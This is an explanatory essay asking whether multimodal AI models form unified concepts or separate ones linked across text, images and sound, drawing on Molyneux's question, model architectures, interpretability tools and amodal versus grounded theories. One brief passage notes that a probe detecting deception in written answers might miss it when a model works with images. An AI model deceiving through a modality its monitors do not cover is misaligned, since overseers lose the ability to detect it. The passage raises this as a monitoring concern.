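# Do multimodal AI models form shared concepts, or separate ones linked across text, images and sound?

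## What the question asks, and how multimodal models are built

A multimodal AI model works with more than one kind of data, usually text and images and sometimes sound or video. Such a model can answer questions about dogs, pick out the dog in a photograph and, in some cases, draw one. It may do this with a single internal concept of a dog, or with a separate concept for each kind of data, linked by training. Philosophers have asked much the same question about people. In 1688 William Molyneux, a Dublin lawyer, sent the philosopher John Locke a puzzle, and Locke printed a version of it in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Molyneux asked whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a globe by touch, could say which was which just by looking if he gained his sight.

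Molyneux thought the man could not tell the cube from the globe by sight, and Locke agreed, because the man knows how a corner feels but could learn how it looks only from experience. *Molyneux’s Question*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the range of later answers. George Berkeley gave the strongest negative answer. He held that sight and touch have nothing in common, so a seen line and a felt line could not add up to one longer line. Gottfried Leibniz thought the man could work out which shape was which if someone told him the two names and gave him time to get used to seeing. He argued that the ideas of a cube and a globe are geometrical and belong to no single sense.

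Sight-restoring surgery later allowed something close to a real test of the question. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* (Cheng, 2015) reviews the best-known modern experiment, in which five newly sighted patients examined an object made of toy blocks and then chose its match from a pair. They scored 98 percent using only touch and 92 percent using only sight. When they felt the object and had to find its match by sight, they scored 58 percent, close to guessing. Three of them tried again later with new objects, the earliest after five days, and scored around 80 percent.

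This suggests a "no" followed by fast learning, but a patient who fails may not see shapes properly yet. The philosopher John Schwenkler, whose objection Cheng discusses, points out that the patients could have got their 92 percent by comparing outlines or counting lines from a single angle, without forming a visual impression of a solid shape to match with touch. Testing with flat shapes might avoid this problem, but blind children find even circles and squares hard to recognise by touch in raised-line drawings. Years of blindness also damage the visual cortex.

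Other results point the other way. In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested two boys born with cataracts in both eyes. Each matched shapes he felt to shapes he saw in nine trials out of ten. But the boys had already been able to see for four or five days, which was long enough to learn, as the earlier patients had shown. A third boy, who had always had one good eye, got only six out of ten, so ten trials may be too few to show much.

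Animals allow a cleaner test because they can be given no chance to learn the match between touch and sight. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in the dark, left them for a day with either smooth or bumpy cubes, and then let them see both kinds for the first time. Chicks kept with smooth cubes spent 61 percent of their choosing time near the smooth one, compared with 45 percent for chicks kept with bumpy cubes. The evidence for human infants is weaker. *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question* (2024), a review of the experiments, reports that some early findings of such matching have been hard to replicate.

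Even a firm "yes" for people would not settle whether sight and touch share concepts or only link separate ones. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* gives the standard reasoning that a man who recognises the cube at once has had no chance to learn how felt shapes look, so sight and touch must share a spatial structure. Adam Smith also answered yes, but he thought that an inborn mechanism links the sensations of touch to separate sensations of sight. Conversely, a man with a single concept of a cube could fail for a few days, until his visual system had learned to call it up. Success and failure at matching are therefore both compatible with either shared or linked concepts, and the same problem arises when researchers test AI models.

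A *modality* is a channel of input or output: text, images or sound for a model, and a sense or the motor system for a person. A *concept* is whatever a mind or model uses to treat different instances as the same kind of thing. A *unified concept* is one internal state that stands for a thing and plays the same role whichever modality is involved. *Linked concepts* are separate states for the same thing, each belonging to one modality, connected by learned associations or some kind of translation. Unlike Smith's inborn link, a model's links have to come from training. Cognitive scientists have a related dispute between amodal theories, which hold that concepts are not in the format of any particular sense, and grounded theories, which hold that concepts are built from perception and action.

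The difference shows most clearly when someone alters a concept. If a model has a unified concept of a dog, altering it should affect what the model writes, recognises and draws. With linked concepts, the written one can change while the visual one stays the same.

### From a word or a picture to vectors

A neural network does arithmetic, so software must first convert every input to numbers. It splits text into tokens, which are often whole words, and looks up each token in a table that gives it a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. At this point, the word "dog" has the same vector in every sentence. The network's layers then repeatedly update that vector using the vectors around it, so "dog" has a different vector in "hot dog" than in "guide dog". The vector at a given layer is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer.

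A digital photograph of a dog is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. Software typically cuts the grid into small squares, called patches, and either a separate network or a single multiplication turns each patch into a vector. One patch may show an ear and another a piece of lawn, and it takes many layers to combine them into a representation of the dog. A recording of a bark is processed similarly. According to LabIndex's *gemma 4 12b*, a third-party summary, one version of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, cuts sound into 40-millisecond windows of 640 numbers each and projects every window directly into the space the model uses for tokens.

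The request "draw a dog" is text, so it enters the model exactly as the word did, but the output has to be an image. Some models produce the image themselves, piece by piece. Others write a description and pass it to a separate image generator, in which case the finished drawing is poor evidence of what the first model represents about how dogs look.

Nothing described so far makes the vector for the word resemble the vectors for the photograph. Any resemblance depends on the training and on the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The three common designs differ in how many weights the modalities share.

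### Three designs and the weights they share

A *dual encoder* has one network for images and another for text. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. During training, CLIP takes a batch of captioned photographs and turns each photograph and each caption into a single vector. Training then adjusts both networks so that each photograph's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to any other caption's in the batch, and each caption's vector is closer to its own photograph's than to any other photograph's. After enough batches, the vector for a new photograph of a dog is closer to the vector for "a photo of a dog" than to the one for "a photo of a cat". CLIP can therefore sort and search images, but it cannot generate text or images.

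The two networks in a dual encoder share no weights. They share only the space that contains their final vectors, and even there text and image vectors tend to occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. A dual encoder could therefore have a unified concept of a dog only in that final space.

An *adapter model* adds image input to an existing language model. A vision network, often the image half of a dual encoder, turns the photograph into patch vectors. A small learned projection converts these to the size and rough form of the language model's token vectors. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the user's question as one sequence, using the same layers for both. Images and text therefore share the language model's weights, which are most of the total, while the vision network and the projection are used only for images. NVIDIA's *gemma 4 26b a4b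 it* (2026), a catalogue page for another version of Gemma 4, lists about 550 million parameters (another word for weights) for the vision network in a model of 25.2 billion.

An adapter model could form a unified concept in its shared layers, but experiments are needed to show whether it does. Because the model outputs text, researchers can't check for the concept by asking the model itself to draw.

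A *unified multimodal model* both reads and generates text and images. In the strictest version, a tokeniser converts each picture into a string of codes from a fixed vocabulary, so that a picture becomes something like a sentence in a foreign language. The model then learns to predict the next item in mixed strings of words and picture codes. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, write this as a single formula:

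p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x is the whole string, T is its length, and any item may be a word or a piece of a picture. The same weights compute every factor. To draw a dog, the model produces picture codes one after another, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Zeng and colleagues use three such models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which differ mainly in their picture codes. UniAR's codes come from a vision network already aligned with language, while the other two use codes optimised for rebuilding pixels.

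The label "unified" covers a wider range of designs than this. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares three models with that label. BAGEL has separate branches for understanding and generation, and two different image encoders. SenseNova-U1 works on pixels without a pretrained vision network. GLM-Omni uses discrete image codes. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone which weights the modalities share.

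Zeng and colleagues point out that shared weights do not guarantee shared concepts. A large network has room to process pictures and words separately. A model's design does seem to affect which layers use visual information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) looked for the layers where interfering with a vision-language direction damaged spatial reasoning. These layers were early (3 to 8) in Qwen3-VL, which projects images into a language model, and late (21 to 28) in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which have a separate path for generation.

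### What the leading models do with images and sound

The companies with the strongest models mostly do not publish their designs. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5*, a vendor's page, notes that Anthropic has not disclosed that model's architecture. The companies do publish which kinds of data their models take in and produce. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input and text output for all its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same input and output types and marks sound and video as unsupported. CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, a reseller's listing, includes image generation among the tools that GPT-6 Astra can call, so when a user asks it for a picture, another model presumably generates it.

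Google offers more modalities and spreads them over several products. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list that runs to November 2026, has separate entries for Gemini 4 Argon, the image model Nano Banana 2.1, the Gemini 3.8 Audio models and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. An earlier version of Omni Flash accepts text, images, sound and video and produces video with sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes it as a combination of Gemini with the company's generative media models, which could mean one network or several run in sequence.

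A model described as "natively multimodal" may still have a separate vision network. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* applies the phrase to the whole Gemma 4 family, including the version that has one. Zeng and colleagues, citing Google and OpenAI, say that some proprietary systems now generate images inside a shared language-model architecture. But for most frontier models, outsiders cannot tell which weights the modalities share. Direct evidence about internal concepts therefore comes largely from smaller, open models, and applying it to frontier models takes some extrapolation.

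### Tools for looking inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal states have several standard tools for studying them. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal state, such as whether the input concerns a dog. A successful probe shows that the state contains this information, but not whether the model uses it.

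A *feature* is a direction in a network's representations that tends to signal one thing. Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature that responds to the word "dog" and to photographs of dogs is evidence about the model's concept of a dog, but not the concept itself, which may involve much more.

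Researchers use the remaining tools to intervene in a model or trace causes within it. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal state to push its output towards some property. To get one for happiness, Zeng and colleagues took 100 pairs of inputs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", subtracted the representations within each pair and averaged the differences. They then added this vector v to a state h, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components that carries out a task. Researchers usually look for one by disabling components, or by swapping in their activity from a different input, and checking whether the model then fails at the task.

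### Why the answer matters

Developers use words to teach a model much of what to aim for and what to avoid. A lesson about cruelty in text may also guide what the model does with a photograph or a voice recording, depending partly on whether the model uses one concept of cruelty for all three. The model may also be more likely to treat a typed request and a picture of that request alike if it uses the same concepts for both. Shared concepts would also matter for monitoring, because a probe that catches deception in written answers may not catch it when the model is working with images.

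## The amodal view: a concept is the same whichever sense it comes through

Amodal theories of concepts became popular alongside the computer. In the 1970s the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an internal code with its own vocabulary and grammar, which he called a language of thought. On this view, the senses supply information, but people do not think in sensory formats. Seeing a dog, hearing one bark and reading the word "dog" all call up the same concept, DOG (written in capitals to distinguish it from the word).

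Psychologists call the step from a perceptual state to such a symbol *transduction*. When someone sees a dog, the early visual system holds something like a picture, in which one part of the pattern corresponds to the ear and another to the tail. Transduction recodes this pattern as the symbol DOG, no part of which stands for the ear or tail, just as no letter of the word "dog" does. A symbol with any other form would work as well, provided the mind used it in the same way. Hearing a bark leads to the same symbol as seeing the dog.

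### Why thought might need such symbols

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn give two related arguments against the idea that the mind is a neural network. One is that thought is *productive*: a finite brain can form an unlimited number of new thoughts. People easily follow the rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, and they could follow a longer version. This is possible if they build thoughts from reusable parts, using rules that can be applied again to their own results. Critics pointed out that people soon get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blame limited memory, since people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper.

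The other argument avoids the dispute about unlimited capacity. Thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the two thoughts about John and the girl must consist of the same parts in different positions.

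Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument shows that thoughts have reusable parts, but not yet that the parts are amodal. Someone who hears a dog behind the door and sees a cat on the sofa can think that the dog will chase the cat, or that the cat will chase the dog. If the mind represented the dog in the format of sound and the cat in the format of sight, it would need some way to join them. A common code would provide one, but it may not be the only way, because the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argues that re-created perceptions can combine too. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that a neural network could implement a system of symbols, so their argument does not rule out amodal concepts in an AI model.

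Abstract concepts are a more direct problem for theories in which concepts are built from the senses. Democracy does not look like anything in particular. People may picture a ballot box or a parliament building, but a dictatorship can have both. Three knocks, three cups and three jumps have no look or sound in common, yet people count them all as three. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes a rough consensus that human thought uses both sensory and amodal representations, and that the evidence on mathematics strongly favours amodal ones. That supports amodal concepts of number, but it does not settle whether a concept like DOG is amodal too.

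We also use concepts to recognize things, make inferences and speak. If a child reads that chocolate is poisonous to dogs, she will take chocolate away from a dog she sees, worry if she hears one chewing a wrapper, and warn her brother. With a single concept, she needs to learn the fact only once, whereas separate concepts for each sense would need some way to share it. Linking five senses in pairs takes ten links for every kind of thing, while connecting each sense to a common concept takes five. This shows only that a common concept would be more efficient, and brains are not always efficient. Newly sighted patients could not at first match what they felt to what they saw, but an amodal theorist can explain this by saying that they still had to learn to convert signals from a new sense into the concepts they already had.

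### Could something think without ever having sensed?

Chalmers argues that a mind that had never had senses could still think, which would mean that not every concept consists of sensory material. He starts from a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, in which a man comes into existence floating in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. This man has senses but is not using them. Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental imagery. It might begin with arithmetic and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

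Chalmers finds such a being conceivable, and he holds that what is conceivable is possible unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise. One reason he considers is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. He accepts something like this for RED but finds it much less plausible for TWO, and he adds that evidence about human concepts would do little to rule out other kinds of mind. Similarly, he finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on a body, on movement or on the environment, but not that all do.

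A pure thinker, meaning a thinker with no senses, could think about itself, about causes and laws, and about whether something outside it causes its thoughts. But Chalmers doubts that it could fully grasp red, loud or painful. If it also had language, it could learn about water or Barack Obama from what others wrote, but its grasp of red would still be partial. He concludes that a lack of senses does not by itself prevent a text-only language model from thinking, and he leaves open whether any such model does think.

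The argument is weakest where it moves from what is conceivable to what is possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible. Chalmers allows that thought might have a hidden nature that ties it to the senses, but he sees no good candidate. Even if he is right, the argument concerns only what some possible mind could do. People and multimodal models do have sensory input, and they might still build their concepts from it.

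### What people born blind know about appearances

People who are blind from birth provide real evidence, though they lack only one sense. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and can reason about what causes things to have their colours. This counts against Locke's view that a blind man told that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture.

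In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults, matched for age and education, cards with the names of 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. Kim and colleagues measured how far the two groups agreed about which animals belonged together and how easily sighted people could put each property into words. The score for the second measure rises when people describe their piles with the same few words.

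| Property | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (rank correlation) | Ease of description (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about the animals' colours. Sighted participants sorted the animals into white, pink and grey piles, but blind participants did not. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearances mainly by remembering descriptions. If they did, the two groups should have agreed most about colour, which is the easiest property to describe.

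The mistakes suggest that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is, as Kim and colleagues conclude. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65 percent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 percent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Over half said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, and sharks do have tiny ones. Colour is hard to infer this way, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

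The gap in colour knowledge has other possible explanations. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), replying to the study in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, argue that what sighted people say does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, blind people may not hear the descriptions they would need. Locke's explanation is that blind people know shapes by touch, so they can connect a described shape to something they have felt, which they cannot do with a colour. Kim and colleagues say their data cannot fully rule this out.

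Brain scans also show that much of how the brain handles concepts develops without vision. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that adults born blind have brain networks specialised for living things, even though they judge the similarity of birds differently from sighted people. But blind and sighted people's brains differ in more than visual input. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that the region that handles vision in sighted people responds to language in people born blind.

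These findings count against the idea that a concept of an elephant must contain visual images. They do not show that the concept is amodal, because blind people may build concepts from hearing and touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered study from 2025, provides some evidence consistent with that possibility. Blind and sighted participants acted out words in silence. Blind participants produced relatively fewer gestures than sighted ones for animals and for objects too large or awkward to handle, but the groups did not differ for objects that people use with their hands.

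### What a concept is about, and what it is made of

Mahon, in *Response to Glenberg*, separates a concept's *content*, which is what it is about, from its *format*, which is the kind of code that represents it. A photograph and a written description can be about the same dog. Similarly, a concept of the colour red is about something visual but need not be in a visual format. The blind participants who attributed fur to hippos therefore differed from the sighted ones in the content of their concepts, but this doesn't show what format either group's concepts are in.

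The same distinction matters in brain research. When people read a word such as "kick", scans often show activity in the parts of the brain that control movement. Many researchers have taken this as evidence that the concept of kicking is partly made of motor information. Mahon and Caramazza (2008), in *A Critical Look at the Embodied Cognition Hypothesis*, argue that this does not follow, because the word may activate an amodal concept, and activity may then spread to the motor system through the connections people need to act on their thoughts. Mahon compares the inference to claiming that his thoughts are in his fingers because someone could work out his words from his muscle activity as he types.

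The motor activity might also affect the concept in return. Mahon points out that a person may change something about themselves after looking in a mirror, but the reflection is still not part of the person. So even if interfering with the motor system slowed someone's understanding of "kick", it would not prove that motor information is part of the concept.

This makes the amodal theory hard to refute with scans, so brain damage is a better test. If motor information is an essential part of the concept KICK, a patient who loses it should lose some understanding of kicking. Mahon and Hickok, in *Arguments about the nature of concepts*, report that patients with damage to sensory or motor systems often have little or no trouble with the corresponding concepts. Barsalou answers that such a patient can rely more on how kicking looks. A concept spread over several senses could survive damage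 to one system, so these cases are weaker evidence for the amodal theory than they first appear.

Mahon and Caramazza propose that a concept has an abstract core, which sensory or motor information fills out when someone uses the concept. They call this grounding by interaction. Thinking about a dog might bring up the feel of fur on one occasion and the sound of barking on another, but the core would be the same both times.

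### How a symbol gets its meaning

The main objection to amodal symbols is that nothing about them explains what they mean. Someone who knew no Chinese could look up a word in a Chinese dictionary, then look up the words in its definition, and go on for years without learning what any of them referred to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He held that a symbol for red has to connect to seeing the color red.

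An amodal theorist can accept the connection but deny that it is part of the symbol. DOG may be about dogs because seeing and hearing dogs regularly activates it, much as smoke sets off a fire alarm without being part of the ringing. Concepts such as AND or CAUSE may get their meaning mostly from the inferences they are used in. Language can also provide the connection, as when Chalmers's thinker reads about Obama and can refer to him because other people's use of the name leads back to him. These replies explain reference better than they explain knowing how red looks, which by Chalmers's own account probably does need the senses.

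### What the view predicts

If a multimodal system has amodal concepts, it should process each kind of input separately at first and then reach a common state. The word "dog", a photograph of a dog and a recording of a bark should all lead to that state, which should have the same effects on what the system infers, says or does whichever input produced it. If text input also activates the parts that process images, that would not count against the view, since the activity could have spread from the common state. Damage to the image-processing parts should stop the system from recognising dogs in photographs but leave its other knowledge of dogs intact, whereas damage to the common state should impair its ability to recognise dogs, make inferences about them and talk about them.

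An AI model could meet these predictions without having symbols of the kind Fodor described. In a neural network, the vector for "dog" usually resembles the vector for "wolf", so its form is not arbitrary the way the letters of a word are. The model's concept of a dog could still be unified. If so, when the model learned something new about dogs from text, it should apply it to dogs in photographs without further training. If it recognised the dog in a photograph but failed to apply the new fact, that would be evidence against a unified concept, provided that it could reason about other things as well from photographs as from text.

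## The grounded view: concepts are built from perception and action

Grounded theories hold that people think about dogs by reusing some of the brain systems they use to see, hear and stroke them, without recoding perceptual states as a different kind of symbol. The idea goes back to Locke and Hume, who both thought that people think in something like images. Barsalou (1999) gave the most detailed modern version in *Perceptual symbol systems*, where he set out to show that concepts made from perception could do everything that amodal symbols are supposed to do.

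### From seeing dogs to having a concept of one

When a child looks at a dog, neurons in her visual system respond to its edges, colours and movements. Attention selects some of this activity, perhaps the response to the shape of the ears, and neurons in a nearby association area (a region that combines signals from other regions) store a record of it. Those neurons can later reactivate part of the original pattern when no dog is there. Barsalou calls the stored record a *perceptual symbol*. It can work unconsciously, and it is much less detailed than a photograph. For example, some visual neurons may respond to stripes regardless of how many there are, so a record of a tiger can include stripes without including their number.

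Records of barking form in hearing areas, and records of throwing a stick form in areas that control movement. As the child meets more dogs, these records become connected in what Barsalou calls a *simulator*, his equivalent of a concept. When she thinks about dogs, her brain runs a *simulation*, which re-enacts a small part of what the simulator contains. One simulation might be mostly of barking and another mostly of wet fur. The child also stores how the word "dog" sounds and connects that record to the simulator, so hearing the word starts a simulation.

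Unlike Fodor's symbols, perceptual symbols have a form that affects what they represent. The word "cup" printed sideways still refers to an upright cup, but tilting a perceptual symbol of a cup produces a symbol of a tilted cup, and detaching the handle produces a symbol of a broken one.

### Doing the work of amodal symbols

Storing a photograph of a dog is not the same as classifying the animal as a dog or predicting that it will bark. Critics have often treated perceptual theories as if they described the mind as a store of such photographs. Barsalou agrees that a store of recordings would not be enough, but argues that simulators can do more.

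A simulator stands for a *type*, such as dogs in general. To recognise a particular dog, or *token* of that type, the brain tries to fit a simulation to what the person sees. If the fit is good, the person has in effect judged that this is a dog. Such judgements can be wrong, as when someone mistakes a scruffy young professor for a student, so simulators can support both true and false beliefs. Simulations also let people infer what they cannot perceive. Someone hiding from an acquaintance in a restaurant can simulate holding up a newspaper and then a matchbook, and find that only the newspaper would cover their own face.

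Simulations can also combine, which is Barsalou's answer to the argument from productivity. The simulator for "above" contains two empty regions of space, one over the other. Filling the upper region with a balloon and the lower one with a cloud produces the thought that a balloon is above a cloud. Anyone who can do this can also put the cloud above the balloon, which is the kind of systematic ability Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. The lower region can also hold a scene with two regions of its own, such as a jet to the left of a cloud, and in principle this nesting has no limit.

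Barsalou adds that people can easily imagine a chair running, because it has legs, but find it hard to imagine a watermelon running. If concepts were amodal symbols, RUN should combine with WATERMELON as easily as with CHAIR. An amodal theorist could reply that people easily understand "the watermelon ran away", even if they struggle to picture it.

Abstract concepts are harder for this view to explain, and Barsalou uses truth as a test case. Suppose someone says there is a balloon above a cloud outside. The listener simulates the scene, looks out of the window and finds that her simulation matches what she sees. After many such experiences she has a simulator for this kind of successful match, which Barsalou proposes is one everyday sense of "true". In his account, falsity involves the same sequence except that the simulation doesn't match, and anger includes a mismatch between the world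 and a goal.

In these accounts, perceptual symbols come from introspection, such as noticing a match or feeling annoyed, as well as from the senses. Barsalou accepts that perception of the outside world alone could not supply abstract concepts. He also accepts that showing how people could represent truth with such symbols does not show that they do.

### The cost of switching modality

If people use their hearing system to think about sounds, effects found in perception should also appear in thought. For example, people waiting for a light, a tone or a touch respond more slowly when the signal comes through a different sense from the last one. Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou (2003), in *Verifying Different Modality Properties for Concepts Produces Switching Costs*, looked for the same delay using only written words.

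Students read statements such as "BLENDER can be LOUD" and pressed a key for true or false. Just before the blender statement, they read one about either another sound ("LEAVES can be RUSTLING") or a property from a different modality, such as taste ("CRANBERRIES can be TART"). The properties came from sight, hearing, taste, smell, touch and movement. Many unrelated statements hid the purpose of the experiment, and nobody told the students to imagine anything. The first experiment had 64 students and the second had 88.

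| Experiment | Same modality as the last statement | Different modality | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, object and property shown together | 1,124 ms | 1,153 ms | 29 ms |
| First, property shown 260 ms after the object | 859 ms | 879 ms | 20 ms |
| Second | 1,186 ms | 1,227 ms | 41 ms |

Association between properties does not seem to explain the delay. An amodal theorist might argue that symbols for sounds are associated with one another, so "rustling" makes "loud" easier to process. The second experiment tested this with pairs of words that people strongly associate, such as "spotless" and "clean". Students took 1,143 milliseconds when the properties were associated and 1,144 when they were not.

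The delay is small, however, at 2 to 4 percent of the response time, and it varied between modalities. Pecher and colleagues list four comparisons for touch, including one from an unpublished experiment, and in three of them students were slightly faster after a switch.

Language may explain part of the slowdown when people switch modality. Louwerse and Connell (2011) found that patterns of words occurring together are enough to sort property words into rough groups: hearing, taste with smell, and sight with touch. These patterns best explained people's fast responses, while the actual modalities best explained their slow ones. The timing of brain activity also suggests a mixture. *Modality switch effects emerge early and increase throughout conceptual processing* reports that switching modality changed electrical activity recorded from the scalp between 270 and 750 milliseconds after the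 property word appeared. It concludes that people may process concepts in modality-specific ways in some tasks, but that the early stage is relatively amodal.

Other experiments changed how an object would look and measured the effect on thought. In *Grounding conceptual knowledge in modality-specific systems*, Barsalou, Simmons and colleagues review several of them. People asked to list the features of a lawn mention roots less often than people asked about a rolled-up lawn, where the roots would be visible. People confirm that a pony has a mane faster if they have just confirmed it for a horse than for a lion, whose mane looks different. After reading about someone hammering a nail into a wall, they respond faster to a horizontal nail than to a vertical one. Word associations could explain some of these results, but they explain the nail result less easily, because the sentence doesn't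 need to mention the nail's orientation.

### What activity in sensory areas means

Brain scans show a similar overlap between thought and perception. According to Barsalou and colleagues, thinking about the colours of objects activates an area near V4, which processes colour, and thinking about how objects move activates areas near those that process visual motion. Thinking about animals, which people know mainly by sight, tends to activate visual areas, while thinking about tools tends to activate areas for action.

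Defenders of grounding first answer Mahon and Caramazza's by-product objection with behavioural evidence. An object's orientation or a switch of modality affects how quickly people answer, which should not happen if the sensory activity came too late to matter. This makes it less likely that the activity is purely a by-product, though, as Mahon argues, it could influence a concept without being part of it.

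Grounded theorists also argue that their theory has an advantage because they predicted effects like these, while amodal theorists explained them afterwards. Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, recalls that many researchers were surprised when the first scans showed activity in brain areas for vision and action. He complains that amodal theorists treat every failed grounded prediction as support for their own view, without direct evidence of amodal symbols. For example, some brain areas carry information about dogs whether people hear the word or see a picture. Researchers have taken these areas to contain an amodal concept, but the word and the picture could both activate visual information about how dogs move. Similarly, a feature in an AI model that responds to both the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog could still be visual.

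Reading an action verb does not always activate the brain's motor areas, which critics take as a sign that motor information is optional. Barsalou replies that no feature of a concept is active every time, and that people use whichever features suit the task. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since the theory would fit both the presence and the absence of motor activity.

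The scans also don't show how the brain stores a concept when it is not in use. In *The Amodality of Language*, Martínez Manrique (2024) distinguishes the format in which people store a concept from the one in which they use it. Someone might store HORSE in an amodal form and re-enact the look of a horse only when thinking about one. He argues that the amodal store would matter little if thinking relied entirely on the re-enactment. Kiefer and Pulvermüller (2012), who support grounding, conclude in *Conceptual representations in mind and brain* that concepts consist of modality-specific features, but they list the causal role of sensory and motor activity among the questions that need more research.

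### Optic aphasia and the number of semantic stores

Brain damage can separate what people know through one sense from what they can say about it. In 1889 the German physician Carl Freund described a condition he called optic aphasia. A patient with this condition who sees a comb can mime combing his hair but cannot name the comb. He still knows the word, because he can name the comb when he holds it or hears it described.

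This is puzzling if all these abilities depend on one concept. The mime suggests that seeing the comb activates the concept COMB, and naming it by touch suggests that the concept still leads to the word. So seeing the comb should lead to the word too.

In 1982 the neuropsychologist Marie-France Beauvois proposed that people have two stores of meanings, one visual and one verbal, and that optic aphasia results from damage to the connection between them. In her account, a patient who sees a comb can mime using it because the signal still reaches the visual store, but cannot name it because the signal can't get from there to the verbal store. Touch has its own path to the verbal store, so the patient can still name a comb by touch. The patient therefore has linked concepts of a comb and has lost one of the links.

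Other researchers suppose that there is a single store and that the damage affects access to it from vision. Jane Riddoch and Glyn Humphreys argued in 1987 that patients may mime an object's use from its shape alone, without fully understanding what it is. In 1990 Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues argued that an object's visible parts can give access to some of the information in the store. For example, a fork's prongs might suggest spearing food. That could be enough for a rough gesture but not for choosing between "fork" and "spoon".

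If this is right, patients should also fail wordless tests that need a full understanding of what they see. In 1995 Argye Hillis and Caramazza described a patient who seemed to understand objects by sight but struggled when a test required finer distinctions between related things. That supports the single store, at least for this patient. A patient who could mime turning a key would be harder to explain this way, because little about a key's shape shows that it turns.

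David Plaut's 2002 computer model suggests a position between the two. It had a single layer of units connecting vision, touch, action and speech, and its training favoured short connections. Units close to one modality gradually specialised in it, but there were no sharp boundaries between specialisms. When Plaut damaged the connections from vision to the units nearest speech, the model became poor at naming objects by sight but could still produce the right gestures and name objects by touch. A network can therefore behave as if it had separate stores even when there is no clear border between its units.

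### Abstraction without amodal symbols

By 2016 Barsalou was stressing that concepts do not reduce to sensory and motor information, and that abstraction occurs throughout human thought. Barsalou explains much of this abstraction by *multimodal compression*, in which association areas in the brain receive signals from several senses and store a shorter summary of what tends to occur together. If an animal that barks usually also has fur and four legs, a single value can stand for all three properties. The summary loses detail but still carries information about the experiences behind it, so the summaries for a dog and a wolf should resemble each other, whereas arbitrary amodal symbols for them would not.

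Language provides another kind of abstraction. People can answer some questions quickly from associations between words, without simulating anything in detail. Someone might agree that dogs bark simply because "dog" and "bark" often go together. Barsalou does not count these associations as amodal symbols, because people hear, see and speak words. He also thinks the brain may register some abstract features, such as magnitude, much as it registers colour.

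These additions make the theory more plausible but bring it closer to its rival. A code for magnitude that responds equally to three knocks and three cups belongs to neither hearing nor sight. A compressed summary of how dogs look, sound and feel may not be in the format of any one sense, and many would call that amodal. Martínez Manrique points out that even Fodor's symbols are not entirely arbitrary, since regular causes connect them to what they stand for.

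Whether a neural network counts as amodal depends on how the term is defined. In 1999 Barsalou described the inner layers of many networks as amodal because their codes depend on random starting weights. In 2016 he cited networks that reduce many dimensions to a few as examples of compression.

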